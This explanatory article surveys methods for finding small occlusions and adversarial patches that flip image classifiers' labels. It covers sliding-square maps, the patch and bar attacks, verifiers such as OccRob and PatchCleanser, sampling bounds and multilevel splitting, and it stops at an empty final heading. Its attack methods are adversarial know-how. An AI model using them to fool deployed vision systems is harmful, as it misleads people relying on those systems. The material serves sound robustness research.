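# Finding Small Occlusions That Change an Image Classifier's Label by Sampling and Search

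## What is an occlusion that flips a label?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "goldfinch" or "toaster". Covering part of the picture can change the label. Sometimes that is reasonable, since a person who can see only a dog's tail may guess wrong too. But a few thin bars or a box over someone's nose can also change the label. Researchers search for such coverings to learn which parts of an image a classifier depends on, to test it before anyone relies on it, or to attack it.

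Zeiler and Fergus (2013) published an early example in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They slid a grey square over a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball and recorded their network's output at each position. The label stayed "pomeranian" at most positions but became "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball in view.

### The basic terms

A classifier is a function f from an image x to a list of probabilities, one per class. The network computes a raw score for each class, and a final step called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. ImageNet, the photo collection used in most experiments in this field, has 1,000 classes. The top label is the class with the highest probability.

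An occlusion is a set of pixels that someone overwrites. Let M be a mask with the value 1 at covered pixels and 0 elsewhere, and let g be the fill, meaning whatever replaces the covered pixels. The occluded image is then

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · g,

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The occluded area is the share of pixels where M is 1. The fill may be black, grey, a random colour or a blurred copy of the image. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, allow any function from pixels to colours, so that a second photograph can serve as the fill. The choice affects what a flip means as well as how often one occurs.

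A flip happens when the top label of x′ differs from the top label of x. In a targeted flip, the new label must also be one the searcher chose beforehand. The change in probability needed for a flip varies a great deal. In MathWorks' software tutorial *Understand Network Predictions Using Occlusion*, the network GoogLeNet gives a photograph of a crossbred dog a 23% probability for "miniature poodle" and 17% for "toy poodle". A small shift would swap those two labels, but an image whose top label starts at 97% needs a much larger one.

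The failure set of an image is the set of all occlusions in a chosen search space that flip its label. It depends on the classifier, image, fill and search space, so allowing two rectangles instead of one, or using a grey fill instead of black, changes the failure set even though the classifier is the same.

Searchers usually cannot look inside the network, or choose not to, so they learn about the failure set through queries. Each query runs the classifier on one occluded image. It returns the class probabilities under score-based access, but only the top label under hard-label access. If an occlusion lowers the probability of "pomeranian" from 0.9 to 0.6, a searcher with score-based access knows that the spot is worth pursuing, while one with hard-label access learns only that the occlusion failed.

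### Writing an occlusion as numbers

If a mask can cover any set of pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph, a common input size, the searcher must decide whether to cover each of 50,176 pixels. Nearly all searches use only simple shapes. An upright rectangle takes four numbers, the coordinates of two opposite corners, so b rectangles take 4b. *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2016) used three black rectangles and so searched over twelve numbers. If the searcher can also choose each rectangle's colour, the red, green and blue values raise the count to seven per rectangle, as in one version of the attack in *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020).

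Rectangles can also tilt. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, work with thin rotated bars, each written as

s = (x_c, y_c, θ, ℓ, w, c),

where (x_c, y_c) is the centre, θ the angle, ℓ the length, w the width and c the colour. That makes eight numbers, counting the colour as three. In their main experiments the length and width stay fixed, often at 24 by 2 pixels, which leaves six to search over. One such bar covers about 0.1% of a 224 by 224 image, so it takes around twenty of them, without overlap, to cover 2%.

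Two details of this bookkeeping cause trouble later. Shapes can overlap, so the occluded area is the area of their union and may be well below the sum of their sizes. And the same picture can correspond to several lists of numbers. Three different black rectangles can go into the list in six orders, all with the same result, and a small rectangle hidden inside a larger one can move about without altering a pixel. Counting lists of numbers is therefore not the same as counting occluded images. (With bars of different colours the order does matter, because later bars paint over earlier ones.)

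### Plain occlusions and adversarial patches

A black box over a dog's face hides the face and adds little else. An adversarial patch also covers pixels, but its texture is optimised to push the classifier towards a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) trained one such texture over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, then printed it as a sticker and laid it on a table beside a banana. VGG16 classified the scene as "banana" with 97% confidence without the sticker, and as "toaster" with 99% confidence with it. An ordinary picture of a toaster, inserted into images in the same way, worked far less well. So the sticker's effect came mostly from its optimised texture; hiding part of the table or resembling a toaster would not explain it.

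The success rate of a patch with optimised texture is very weak evidence of how a blank box of the same size would perform. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) divided ImageNet photographs into 196 squares. When they applied ordinary corruptions at the highest severity to 32 randomly chosen squares, about 16% of the image, ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network) misclassified 3.7% of the pictures and DeiT-small (a vision transformer) misclassified 1.8%. When they instead optimised the texture of a single square, about 0.5% of the image, the figures rose to 30.6% and 61.5%. Unlike a blank box, a corrupted square can let some of the original show through, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

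Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, call an occlusion uniform if all its pixels share one value c, and non-uniform if each pixel can take its own. They studied networks whose neurons output only +1 or −1. For these networks, checking every position and colour of a uniform rectangle takes time polynomial in the size of the problem. When the rectangle's position is fixed, the input to each first-layer neuron is a linear function of c, so each neuron switches at most once as c increases. N such neurons divide the colour range into at most N + 1 intervals. The network's output is constant within each interval, so it is enough to test one colour from each. This method doesn't work for non-uniform occlusions. Their pixel values can encode the variables of any logical formula, so that finding a flip amounts to satisfying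 the formula. This makes the problem NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known.

In practice, the border between removing information and adding it is less sharp. Yang and colleagues found that one-colour rectangles do badly at targeted flips, and reasoned that such rectangles remove information but add none. Yet Gupta and colleagues got targeted flips with plain coloured bars on 43% of images for ResNet-50 and 80% for VGG16, covering a nominal 2% of the image and using up to 10,000 queries. They used dozens of short bars, each with its own colour, which together probably act as a coarse texture. Even a single grey square adds four edges that were not in the scene. For this reason, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) tried heavy blur as an alternative to a blank fill in *One Explanation is Not Enough*.

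### An image with four regions

In a small invented example, an image has four equal regions, A, B, C and D. Its label stays the same if C is visible or if A and B are both visible, and flips otherwise. Each region is either covered or not, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible occlusions, counting the empty one.

| Number of regions covered | Label survives | Label flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing covered | |
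| 1 | A, B, C, D | |
| 2 | AB, AD, BD, CD | AC, BC |
| 3 | ABD | ABC, ACD, BCD |
| 4 | | ABCD |

Six of the 16 occlusions flip the label. An occlusion must cover C and also A, B or both to flip it. That gives three combinations, and each works with or without D, which has no influence, so the total is six.

A sufficient region is a part of the image that keeps the label when everything else is hidden. C alone is sufficient, and so is A together with B. AC and BC are minimal flipping occlusions because uncovering either part of one restores the label. Here they are also the smallest, each covering 50% of the image. A minimal occlusion is not always the smallest. If B were twice the size of A, BC would still be minimal, but only AC would be smallest.

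Real classifiers show this either-or structure. Shitole and colleagues divided each ImageNet photograph into 49 squares and searched for minimal groups of squares that, on their own, kept at least 90% of VGGNet's original confidence. Their widest search found two to five such groups with no square in common in 18% of images, and in 31% when two groups could share one square. They describe this as an "or" of several "and"s, which is the form of the rule for A, B and C.

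In the invented case, covering more of the image never restores the original label. With a real network it can, so an occlusion that contains a flipping occlusion may itself fail to flip the label. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that a network labels "ladybug" when nothing is covered. A small set of its pixels is also enough for "ladybug", but adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changes the label to "eft" (a young newt).

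### Four goals for a search

A search can aim to find any flip at all, the smallest flip, many different flips, or the frequency of flips.

The easiest goal is to find any occlusion that flips the label. Covering the whole four-region image achieves this, though even that can fail on a real network, which may give a blank image the original label. The goal becomes interesting once the occluded area is limited to, say, 2% of the image. Success then proves that a failure exists, but an unsuccessful search proves little. As *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out for attacks in general, when none has worked yet, nobody knows whether one will. The result also depends on the search algorithm. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) retrained a network on the failures that one algorithm had found. The network had become more robust when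 measured with that algorithm, but not when measured with their own, more precise one. They studied slight changes to all pixels, but the same point applies to occlusions.

Finding the smallest flip takes more work, because one has to rule out every smaller occlusion. A search that stops at ABCD has found a flip twice the necessary size. Finding AC gives a smallest flip but no hint that BC also flips the label. Missing BC matters to someone who wants to repair the classifier, because BC flips the label even when A is fully visible.

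Many of the flips a search finds may share one failure mode. Four of the six occlusions in the failure set (AC, ABC, ACD and ABCD) cover both A and C. A search could return all four and still miss the failure mode in which B and C are covered and A is not.

Unlike the other goals, frequency requires a probability distribution over occlusions, or occlusion prior. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that the prediction stays correct under a random perturbation. For an image that starts out correctly classified, the frequency of flips is 1 minus that probability. If all 16 occlusions of the four-region image are equally likely, the frequency is 6/16, or 37.5%. If instead each region is covered independently with probability p, the frequency is 2p² − p³, or 1.9% for p = 0.1, even though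 the failure set is the same. At 1.9%, fifty random draws will miss every flip nearly two times in five, so a searcher can have a fair idea of the frequency without having found a flip.

A network can also be confident in the right label on average and still get some distorted images wrong. Fawzi and Frossard tested a handwritten-digit network under slight geometric distortions and found that its average confidence in the right digit was 0.96. They then searched for exceptions and found a variety, including mildly distorted 2s that the network labelled 7, 8 or 3.

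### From sliding a square to searching

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network located the object or only used its surroundings; they weren't looking for flips. They drew one map of the correct class's probability at each position of the square and another of the top label. The method is still in everyday use. MathWorks supplies a ready-made function that maps the change in score and lets users set the size of the square and the step between positions. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a 2014 variant that fills the square with random pixel values instead of grey.

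Sliding a single square over an image can miss occlusions that flip the label. When a one-region square moves over the four-region image, it covers A, B, C and D in turn, and the label stays the same each time.

Fawzi and Frossard's three rectangles could cover several places at once and take any size. They searched the possible combinations with the Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that spends most of its time where flips are likely and the prior is high. On VGG-Face, a face-recognition network, a fairly small box over the nose was often enough to change the label, and one of their occlusions made the network identify Daniel Craig as Anna Gunn. Yang and colleagues credit Fawzi and Frossard with the first patch attack that needs no access to the network's internals. They objected that the walk uses too many queries, and trained a reinforcement-learning agent to place the rectangles instead.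 By 2026 Gupta and colleagues could flip 98.4% of their ImageNet test images on ResNet-50 with bars over a nominal 2% of the picture, using an average of 796 queries. Fawzi and Frossard had wanted to explore the whole space of failures, whereas the untargeted search in *STROKE* stops working on an image as soon as it finds one.

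## Can every possible occlusion be checked?

Every position of a single square of fixed size and colour can be checked. A 50-pixel square fits into a 224 by 224 image at 175 × 175 = 30,625 positions, and running a classifier that many times is manageable. There are too many possibilities to check once the shape can vary and there can be more than one occlusion.

Two vertical and two horizontal grid lines define an upright rectangle. An image of this size has 225 lines in each direction, which gives 25,200 pairs of vertical lines and 25,200 pairs of horizontal lines. There are therefore 25,200², or about 635 million, possible rectangles. Fawzi and Frossard used three rectangles, which allow about 4.3 × 10²⁵ combinations. The times below assume 10,000 queries a second and a fixed fill.

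| Search space for one image | Number of occlusions | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| One 50-pixel square | 30,625 | 3 seconds |
| One rectangle of any size | 6.4 × 10⁸ | 18 hours |
| Two rectangles | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | 640,000 years |
| Three rectangles | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ years |

At full resolution, it is possible to check every occlusion made of one rectangle, but not every occlusion made of two. Limiting a single rectangle to 2% of the image's area still leaves about 146 million possibilities, nearly a quarter of the total, because so many rectangles are long and thin. Allowing the rectangle to be any of the 16.8 million colours in an ordinary image file would multiply the number of checks by 16.8 million, which far outweighs the reduction from limiting the area.

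A coarser grid helps much more. If corners can lie only on every 16th pixel, 11,025 rectangles remain, and trying every set of three takes about 258 days. With corners on every 32nd pixel, it takes a little over two hours. But the search misses any flip that needs finer placement, so such a grid is mainly useful for comparing a sampler's results with those of an exhaustive search.

### One square at every position

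In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) checked every position of a 7 × 7 pixel grey square on handwritten digits from MNIST. The images are only 28 × 28 pixels, so moving the square one pixel at a time gave 22 × 22 = 484 positions per image. They had trained their network on partly covered digits. On most images, the network gave the correct label at all but a few scattered positions, but a few images had large clusters of positions that produced a wrong label.

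They also attacked every position with a textured patch, optimising the texture at each position to produce a label chosen in advance. A 6-pixel patch succeeded in at least one position on 45 of 100 digits. On those digits, it worked at an average of 41 of the 529 positions (8%), so position mattered a great deal even when the texture could adapt to it. McCoyd and colleagues warned that checking positions one pixel apart takes too much computation at higher resolutions.

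*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) tests patches with fixed textures on ImageNet photographs. Its dataset, PatchMap, uses ten existing adversarial patches, each optimised for a different target class. The researchers pasted each patch at three sizes, at positions two pixels apart on a grid, and recorded ResNet-50's label and confidence at each position. The table gives success rates for the "Plate" patch, counting only images that ResNet-50 labels correctly without a patch.

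| Side of the patch | Occluded area | Random location | Location guided by segmentation | Best location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 5.0% | 39% | 46% | 84% |
| 25 pixels | 1.2% | 19% | 21% | 79% |
| 10 pixels | 0.2% | – | – | 69% |

The last column gives the share of images on which at least one location fools the network. A second patch, "Guitar", reached 94%, 82% and 71% at the three sizes. Shrinking a patch therefore lowers its success rate far more at a random location than at the best one. If the random locations came from the same grid, the 50-pixel "Plate" worked at an average of 46% of locations on images where at least one location worked (0.39 divided by 0.84), and the 25-pixel version worked at 24%.

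The guided placement needs no queries. A second network, trained to outline objects, estimates how likely each pixel is to belong to an object, and the patch goes where it covers the most object. This raised the success rate over random placement by seven percentage points at 50 pixels and two at 25. For a 10-pixel patch, Kimhi and colleagues give figures only for the smaller network ResNet-18, where guidance raised the success rate from 18% to 27%. Covering the object clearly helps, but it still falls far short of using the best location. In their example maps, much of the object was not especially vulnerable.

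A 10-pixel patch covers 100 of the image's 50,176 pixels, which is 0.2%, not barely 2% as the paper states. The paper's count of forward passes (runs of the network) also needs explaining. Ten patches, three sizes, 50,000 images and 12,544 grid points make 1.9 × 10¹⁰ placements, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ after dropping those that extend beyond the frame, but the paper reports 1.1 × 10⁸ passes. The two counts would roughly agree if each pass handled a batch of about 130 images. However, the paper also describes the release as about 100 million predictions, which would be enough for the full sweep on only some 370 images, so it is unclear how many images the 84% is based on.

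All ten patches have optimised textures, so PatchMap gives no success rate for a blank square. It does show that testing a single placement can badly underestimate the worst case.

### Proofs that cover many occlusions at once

Trying positions one by one also misses the positions between them. A sticker in front of a camera can cover half a pixel, and there are infinitely many such positions. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OccRob*, dealt with this by representing the occlusion as a small neural network that takes the position and size of a rectangle and outputs the occluded image.

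The first layers compare each row and column with the edges of the rectangle. They produce a number r_i between 0 and 1 for how far row i is covered, and a number c_j for column j. The next layers compute

s_ij = max(0, r_i + c_j − 1) and x′_ij = x_ij + s_ij (μ − x_ij),

where x_ij is the original pixel and μ the fill. A pixel takes the fill colour completely when both its row and its column are fully covered. In one of their examples, a 2 by 2 image has brightness 0.4 and 0.6 in the top row and 0.55 and 0.72 in the bottom row. A one-pixel black square over the top right pixel turns 0.6 into 0. If the square slides down by half a pixel, it dims both right-hand pixels by half, to 0.3 and 0.36.

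Guo and colleagues attached these layers to the front of the classifier, so that one network maps the occlusion's position to a label. They then used a solver called Marabou to check whether any position in the allowed range gives another label the top score. The solver works through the network's ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each ReLU is therefore in one of two states, and within any fixed combination of states the whole network is linear and easy to analyse. The solver either finds a position that flips the label or proves that none exists. To save time, Guo and colleagues split the range of positions into smaller boxes and tested the most likely wrong labels first.

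They tested six networks with between 70 and 1,300 ReLUs, trained on MNIST digits or German traffic signs. For one-colour squares 1 to 10 pixels wide, the average check took from 6 seconds on the smallest traffic-sign network to 288 seconds on the largest digit network. A more direct translation into constraints ran out of time on both of the largest networks. In another test, each covered pixel could change by its own amount, up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A 5-pixel square could then change the label of 22 of 30 digits on a network with 600 ReLUs. Finding a label change took 97 seconds on average, and proving that none existed took 340.

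The solver is a slow way to check occlusions if only whole-pixel positions matter. A 5-pixel square has 576 such positions on an MNIST digit, and a classifier this small can process all of them in well under a second. The solver is useful for positions between pixels and for pixel values that vary freely, because those possibilities can't all be checked one by one. It can only handle small networks, though, and ResNet-50's first layer alone has about 800,000 ReLUs.

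Guo and colleagues also state that checking occlusions is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even with a single colour. With a single colour and whole-pixel positions, checking every placement of a rectangle of a given size takes at most one query per image pixel, so any hardness must come from the continuous quantities. Their argument also has a gap, because it relies on the problem being a special case of one known to be NP-complete, and special cases can be easy.

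Goyal and Dutta's hardness result, which applies to binarized networks and freely chosen pixel values, is better supported. But the occlusion that encodes the logical formula in their proof covers the whole image, so the result doesn't show that small occlusions are hard to check. NP-completeness also doesn't rule out a solver that is quick on most networks people use.

Verifiers from 2026 go further in some respects. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that a label survives any change to any five pixels. A 28 by 28 image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels, too many to try one by one, and each pixel can take any value. The program instead puts a lower bound on the right label's lead over its rivals for a whole family of pixel sets at once. It approximates the network with linear functions, works out how much each pixel could reduce the lead, and subtracts the largest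 reductions the family allows. If some lead remains, no change to any set in the family can alter the label. Otherwise, the program splits the family and tries again, and it passes the cases it still can't settle to an exact solver.

Part of the splitting relies on covering designs, which *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) used earlier for the same problem. Suppose any two of the pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8 may change. The three groups {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} together contain all six possible pairs, so three proofs are enough. With five changed pixels, Deng and colleagues verified 87.2% of their candidate cases on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 85.9% on convolutional ones, in 151 seconds. The strongest earlier tool verified 42.5% and 61.4%, respectively.

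Such a proof also covers every blank occlusion of up to five pixels, whatever its shape or colour, so any blank occlusion that changes the label must cover at least six. But five pixels are only 0.6% of an MNIST image, and the largest images tested were 32 by 32 pixels.

Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, avoid listing locations by making the location one of the unknowns in an optimisation problem. They divide a digit into fixed blocks of four pixels, let the attacker alter one block, and then solve an easier problem that allows slightly more than the attacker could do. A proof of safety for the easier problem also holds for the real one, but a failed proof does not supply a change that flips the label. On a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained to resist attacks,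 they proved 91 of 100 digits safe against one chosen wrong label. The length of the attacker's change (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes) could be at most 0.1, whereas blackening four white pixels is a change of length 2. They leave high-resolution images and modern architectures to future work.

OccRob's construction outputs an ordinary network, so it could also benefit from better general-purpose solvers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare the current ones in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics cards and accepts convolutional networks and transformers as well as fully connected networks like those Guo and colleagues used. But a solver may accept a network and still be unable to prove anything about it in a reasonable time, and none of the occlusion results above is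 for images close to 224 by 224 pixels. Many verifiers also model the classifier using exact arithmetic, while the classifier itself rounds its numbers, so an occlusion that leaves two labels almost tied can produce a different label when someone runs it.

### A few large masks in place of many small ones

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) gets guarantees for full-size photographs with a few hundred queries. It defends against adversarial patches by hiding the patch and classifying what is left. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the method uses a fairly small set of large masks, arranged so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it lies.

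For an image of side n, a patch of side p and k masks in each direction, the step between masks and the side of each mask are

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A 32-pixel patch covers 2% of a 224-pixel image. With k = 6 the step is 33 and each mask is 64 pixels wide. If the patch sticks out to the right of the first mask, which covers pixels 0 to 63, it must start at pixel 33 or later, and that is where the second mask begins. In two dimensions, 36 masks take care of all 37,249 positions of the patch.

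Xiang and colleagues test whether the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including the same mask twice, which takes 666 queries. If the image passes, no patch of the assumed size can change its label, whatever the patch's texture, provided the classifier runs inside their defence.

The defence first classifies the image under each single mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose label differed from the majority and adds every possible second mask in turn. If the label stays the same under every second mask, the defence returns it. If this happens for none of those first masks, it returns the majority label. On an image that passed the test, a first mask that hides the patch gives the right label under every second mask. A first mask that leaves the patch visible may give a wrong label, but one of the second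 masks will hide the patch and restore the right one. The second round therefore rejects any wrong minority label but keeps the right label if it is in the minority.

For a 2% patch, 62.1% of ImageNet test images passed with a vision transformer and 53.0% with a version of ResNet-50. Without masks, the classifiers were right on 84.8% and 82.3% of images. Although the experiment was not meant to test plain occlusions, the difference shows that at least 22.7% of all images for the transformer, and 29.3% for the ResNet, had the right label when uncovered and a wrong one under some pair of masks. That is at least 27% and 36% of the images each classifier got right with nothing covered. The masks only set pixels to zero, and two of them cover at most 16% of the image.

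Each of these failures is a specific occlusion, made of one or two squares, that changes the label. The occlusion need not be small, and two 64-pixel masks can completely hide a small object. Images that the classifier already gets wrong without a mask can also fail the test, so the comparison with plain accuracy is necessary.

A pass guarantees the label only when the classifier is used with the two rounds of masking. As the ladybug photograph showed, uncovering more of an image can change its label. A 32-pixel black square might therefore flip the bare classifier's label even if that label survives the 64-pixel mask around the square.

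The same method works for other shapes. Xiang and colleagues showed that six rectangles, measuring 5 × 224, 12 × 83, 23 × 38, 39 × 20, 84 × 12 and 224 × 5 pixels, can hide every rectangle that covers at most 1% of the image. For example, a rectangle between 6 and 12 pixels high can be at most 83 pixels wide, so the second of the six hides it. Of 500 random ImageNet images, 49.8% passed the test for all such rectangles, compared with 68.2% for a 1% square alone.

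Later work extends the method. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) applies the pair test to classifiers that give an image several labels, and *MRCert* (2026) uses combinations of up to four masks to certify images that may already carry a patch.

With several patches, the number of combinations to check again becomes a problem. Hiding two patches takes two masks, so the test must try every combination of four. With 36 masks to choose from, that means 82,251 combinations per image, and a test for three patches would need about 4.5 million. In the same sample of 500 images, 45.8% passed the test for two 1% squares.

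## How often does a random occlusion flip the label?

When there are too many occlusions to check, a researcher can draw some at random and count the flips. If the draws follow an occlusion prior π, the flip probability of an image x is

p(x) = P(top label of x′ ≠ top label of x).

If a rectangle's grid lines are picked uniformly at random, it covers about a ninth of the image on average, far above the 2% limit in *STROKE*. Fawzi and Frossard made their prior proportional to exp(−O/σ²), where O is the number of covered pixels, which gives larger occlusions less weight. A smaller σ strengthens this effect.

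Few researchers have estimated how often a random occlusion flips a classifier's label. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists fifteen works that estimate how often random changes to an input alter a network's output. Twelve use pixel noise, two use transformations such as rotation, and one alters the characters of a text. None uses occlusions, so most of the methods below come from work on noise.

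### Flip probability and average robustness

Fawzi and Frossard measured something slightly different. Their robustness score for an image is the average confidence in the true label ℓ over occlusions θ from the prior:

μ(x) = E[ f_ℓ(x′) ].

Averaging μ(x) over images gives a global score, ρ.

Suppose a network gives the true label a confidence of 0.55 under every occlusion of one image. The average robustness is only 0.55, yet the label never flips. On another image, the confidence is 0.99 under 90% of occlusions and 0.01 under the rest. The average robustness is 0.892, but one occlusion in ten flips the label.

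When the network labels the uncovered image correctly, the average robustness μ limits the flip probability p. After a flip, the true label's confidence is at most ½, because some other class has at least as much. The average robustness is therefore at most 1 − p/2, so p is at most 2(1 − μ). For example, an average robustness of 0.96 allows a flip probability of up to 8%. It gives no useful lower bound on p, because with 1,000 classes a label can have the highest confidence even when that confidence is very low. If the network starts with a wrong label, an occlusion that corrects it counts as a flip but raises the average robustness.

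Fawzi and Frossard reported scores for geometric distortions, such as 0.67 for GoogLeNet on ImageNet, but none for occlusions.

### How many draws are enough?

Both quantities are averages of numbers between 0 and 1, so the same bound covers both. Hoeffding's inequality, which Fawzi and Frossard use in their supplement, applies to the mean of N independent values in that range. The probability that the mean misses its expected value by t or more is at most 2exp(−2Nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for N gives

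N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

Keeping the error to at most 0.05 with 95% confidence (t = δ = 0.05) takes N = 738 draws. Keeping it to at most 0.01 at the same confidence takes 18,445. The formula doesn't depend on the number of rectangles, so three rectangles need no more draws than one.

This works for a single image. To estimate the average over images, Fawzi and Frossard draw M images and N occlusions for each. The first part of their theorem requires M ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2t²), which is correct if every image gets its own draws. The second part is false. It requires only NM ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2t²) when the prior is the same for all images.

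As the number of occlusions sampled from one image grows, the estimate approaches that image's robustness, μ(x), which need not equal the average over all images. For example, if half of all images have a robustness of 1 and the other half 0, the true average is 0.5, but an estimate from one image is either 0 or 1, so it is always wrong by 0.5. Yet according to the theorem, 738 occlusions would be enough to put the estimate within 0.05 of the true average with 95% confidence.

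The mistake is in the supplement's proof. It treats all NM confidences as independent because the images and occlusions are independent of each other. But two confidences from the same image share that image, and if it is an easy one, both will tend to be high. (Hoeffding's inequality also needs all the values to be jointly independent, while the proof only asserts independence between pairs.) With fresh occlusions for each image, the variance of the estimate is

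B/M + W/(NM),

where B is the variance of μ(x) between images and W the average variance within an image. Extra occlusions per image reduce only the W term. For a fixed number of queries, the best plan is therefore to use as many images as possible, with one occlusion each.

This mistake affects how to read the published scores. Fawzi and Frossard used 200 images and 100 distortions per image on ImageNet. Their second condition would guarantee an error below 0.01, but the correct one guarantees only 0.096. The four networks scored between 0.62 and 0.68, so their scores differ by less than that. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the ranking, though the ranking may well be right, because Hoeffding's bound is pessimistic and testing all the networks on the same images would make the comparison more precise.

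An average over images also doesn't show how the flips are distributed among them. ResNet-50's 3.7% error rate in Gu and colleagues' test with randomly chosen corrupted squares could mean that it misclassifies every image under 3.7% of the possible choices of squares, or that it misclassifies 3.7% of images under all of them. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, point out that a few fragile inputs usually dominate the global rate. Plain sampling can measure that rate easily, but the rate for a single robust image may be far too low to measure this way.

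### When no draw flips the label

If the flip probability is p, the chance of seeing no flip in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 random occlusions produce no flips, we can bound the flip probability at about 0.1%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound of 2.5% for the same draws because it doesn't take into account that the count was zero.

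Even when the flip probability is low, many occlusions can flip the label. If the 3,000 draws came uniformly from the 146 million single rectangles within the 2% limit, up to 146,000 of those rectangles might still flip it. The bound depends on the prior, and it doesn't hold if the draws come from a search or a random walk, where each occlusion depends on the one before.

Testing many images takes more draws per image. With 3,000 draws each, the bound for any single image holds with 95% confidence, but among 100 images a few bounds could easily be wrong. For 95% confidence that all 100 bounds hold, each image needs about 7,600 draws without a flip.

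### Why rare flips defeat plain sampling

An error of 0.05 is too large to be useful when p is one in a million. The standard error of a plain estimate from N draws, as a fraction of p, is √((1 − p)/(pN)). Reducing it to 10% takes about 100/p draws, as Walter (2015) also notes in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables*. For p = 10⁻⁶ that is 10⁸ draws, or nearly three hours per image at 10,000 queries a second. Estimating p to within 10% with 95% confidence takes almost four times as long, because the standard error must then be about 5%.

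Finding one occlusion that flips the label takes far fewer random draws than estimating the probability p of a flip. At p = 10⁻⁶, three million draws have a 95% chance of including at least one flip. At p = 10⁻⁹, reaching the same chance takes more than three days per image, and estimating p with 10% relative error takes 116 days.

### Multilevel splitting

Plain sampling throws away a lot of information, because it treats an occlusion that almost flips the label like one that has no effect. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use the margin between the labels instead. For a raw class score z_c and original top label k, the score of an occluded image is

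s = max over c ≠ k of (z_c − z_k).

The margin is negative while the original label has the highest score and reaches 0 when another label's score equals it. Score-based access is enough to compute the margin, since the difference between two raw scores equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses the same margin.

Webb and colleagues adapted a technique called adaptive multilevel splitting, which replaces one rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. For levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0,

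P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

Applied to occlusions, the algorithm would run like this:

1. Draw N occlusions from the prior and compute their scores.
2. Set the level at the score that the best tenth reach, or at 0 if that is lower. Record the share of occlusions at or above it.
3. Discard the others and refill the set to N by copying survivors at random.
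4. Move each copy by M small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the level. A Metropolis–Hastings rule, similar to the one in Fawzi and Frossard's sampler, keeps the moves in line with the prior.
5. Return to step 2 until the level reaches 0, then multiply the recorded shares.

If six rounds each keep a tenth of the occlusions and 30% of the last set flip the label, the estimated probability of a flip is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 × 10⁻⁷. The last set also provides examples of occlusions that flip the label.

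When no flip exists, the levels can approach 0 without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report zero, which does not prove that no flip exists.

Splitting takes roughly N × M × K queries. With the settings from their first experiment, N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ takes about 6 × 10⁷ queries, not much below the 10⁸ needed for plain sampling. At 10⁻¹², splitting takes about 1.2 × 10⁸ queries, compared with 10¹⁴ for plain sampling. Fewer moves per round reduce the number of queries, but the copies then stay too similar to one another and the estimate gets worse.

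That first experiment used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. An exact verifier had already shown that, of 500 properties of this network, 172 could fail and 328 could not. Splitting found a failure for all 172 and reported zero for the rest. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws missed eight of the rarest failures and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting.

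All the image experiments used noise that changed every pixel at random by up to a fixed amount. On MNIST digits and small colour photographs, the splitting estimates matched those from 5 × 10⁹ plain random samples wherever failures were common enough to compare. The colour photographs have about four times as many input values as the digits and needed more moves per round. Webb and colleagues also tested a network with about two million parameters. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate there and agreed with plain sampling, which took about an hour.

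### Splitting with occlusions instead of noise

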